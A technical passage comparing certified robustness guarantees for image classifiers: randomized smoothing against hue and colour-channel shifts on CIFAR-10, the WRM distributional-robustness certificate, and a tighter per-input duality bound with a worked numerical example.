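Their main numerical results concern natural changes to images, with distance measured by the parameters of the change instead of by pixels. For hue, the classifier rotates all colours by a random angle. An image and its hue-shifted version then produce the same distribution of noisy copies, so hue shifts cannot reduce accuracy, and the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. For changes in the balance of red, green and blue, the classifier keeps one randomly chosen channel and rescales it,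 which gives 87.1% for shifts of any size. Such changes can be very large in Euclidean distance, so WRM's certificate would be useless against them. However, a shift that also alters the pixels even slightly in any other way is at infinite distance, so the guarantee does not cover it.

They also tested Euclidean distance with pixel noise, the setting closest to WRM. The certified accuracy was well above the accuracy of an undefended network facing an attacker who changes only the images that need the smallest perturbations, but the paper shows this only in a plot.

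Kumar and colleagues do not compare their certificate with WRM experimentally. They cite *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* among methods that need a Lipschitz constant for the network, and this constant becomes extremely large for deep networks. WRM actually needs a smoothness constant, but the same objection applies.

A tighter certificate is possible if the user estimates the error probability $p_i$ separately for each input. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that implies that moving an input by $\delta$ can raise its error probability to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + \delta/\sigma)$. Duality then gives, for every $\gamma \ge 0$,

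$$\text{error}(P) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\delta\ge0}\Big\{\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\Big) - \gamma\delta^2\Big\}\Big].$$

The maximum is over a single number, so a program can find it for any penalty without gradients or a smoothness condition. Suppose every input has an error probability of 2% under noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, and the budget is 0.01. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues limits the error to 10.0%, while this bound, with the best $\gamma$, limits it to 3.2%. However, this bound requires reliable upper limits on the individual $p_i$, which can take thousands of noisy copies per input instead of one.
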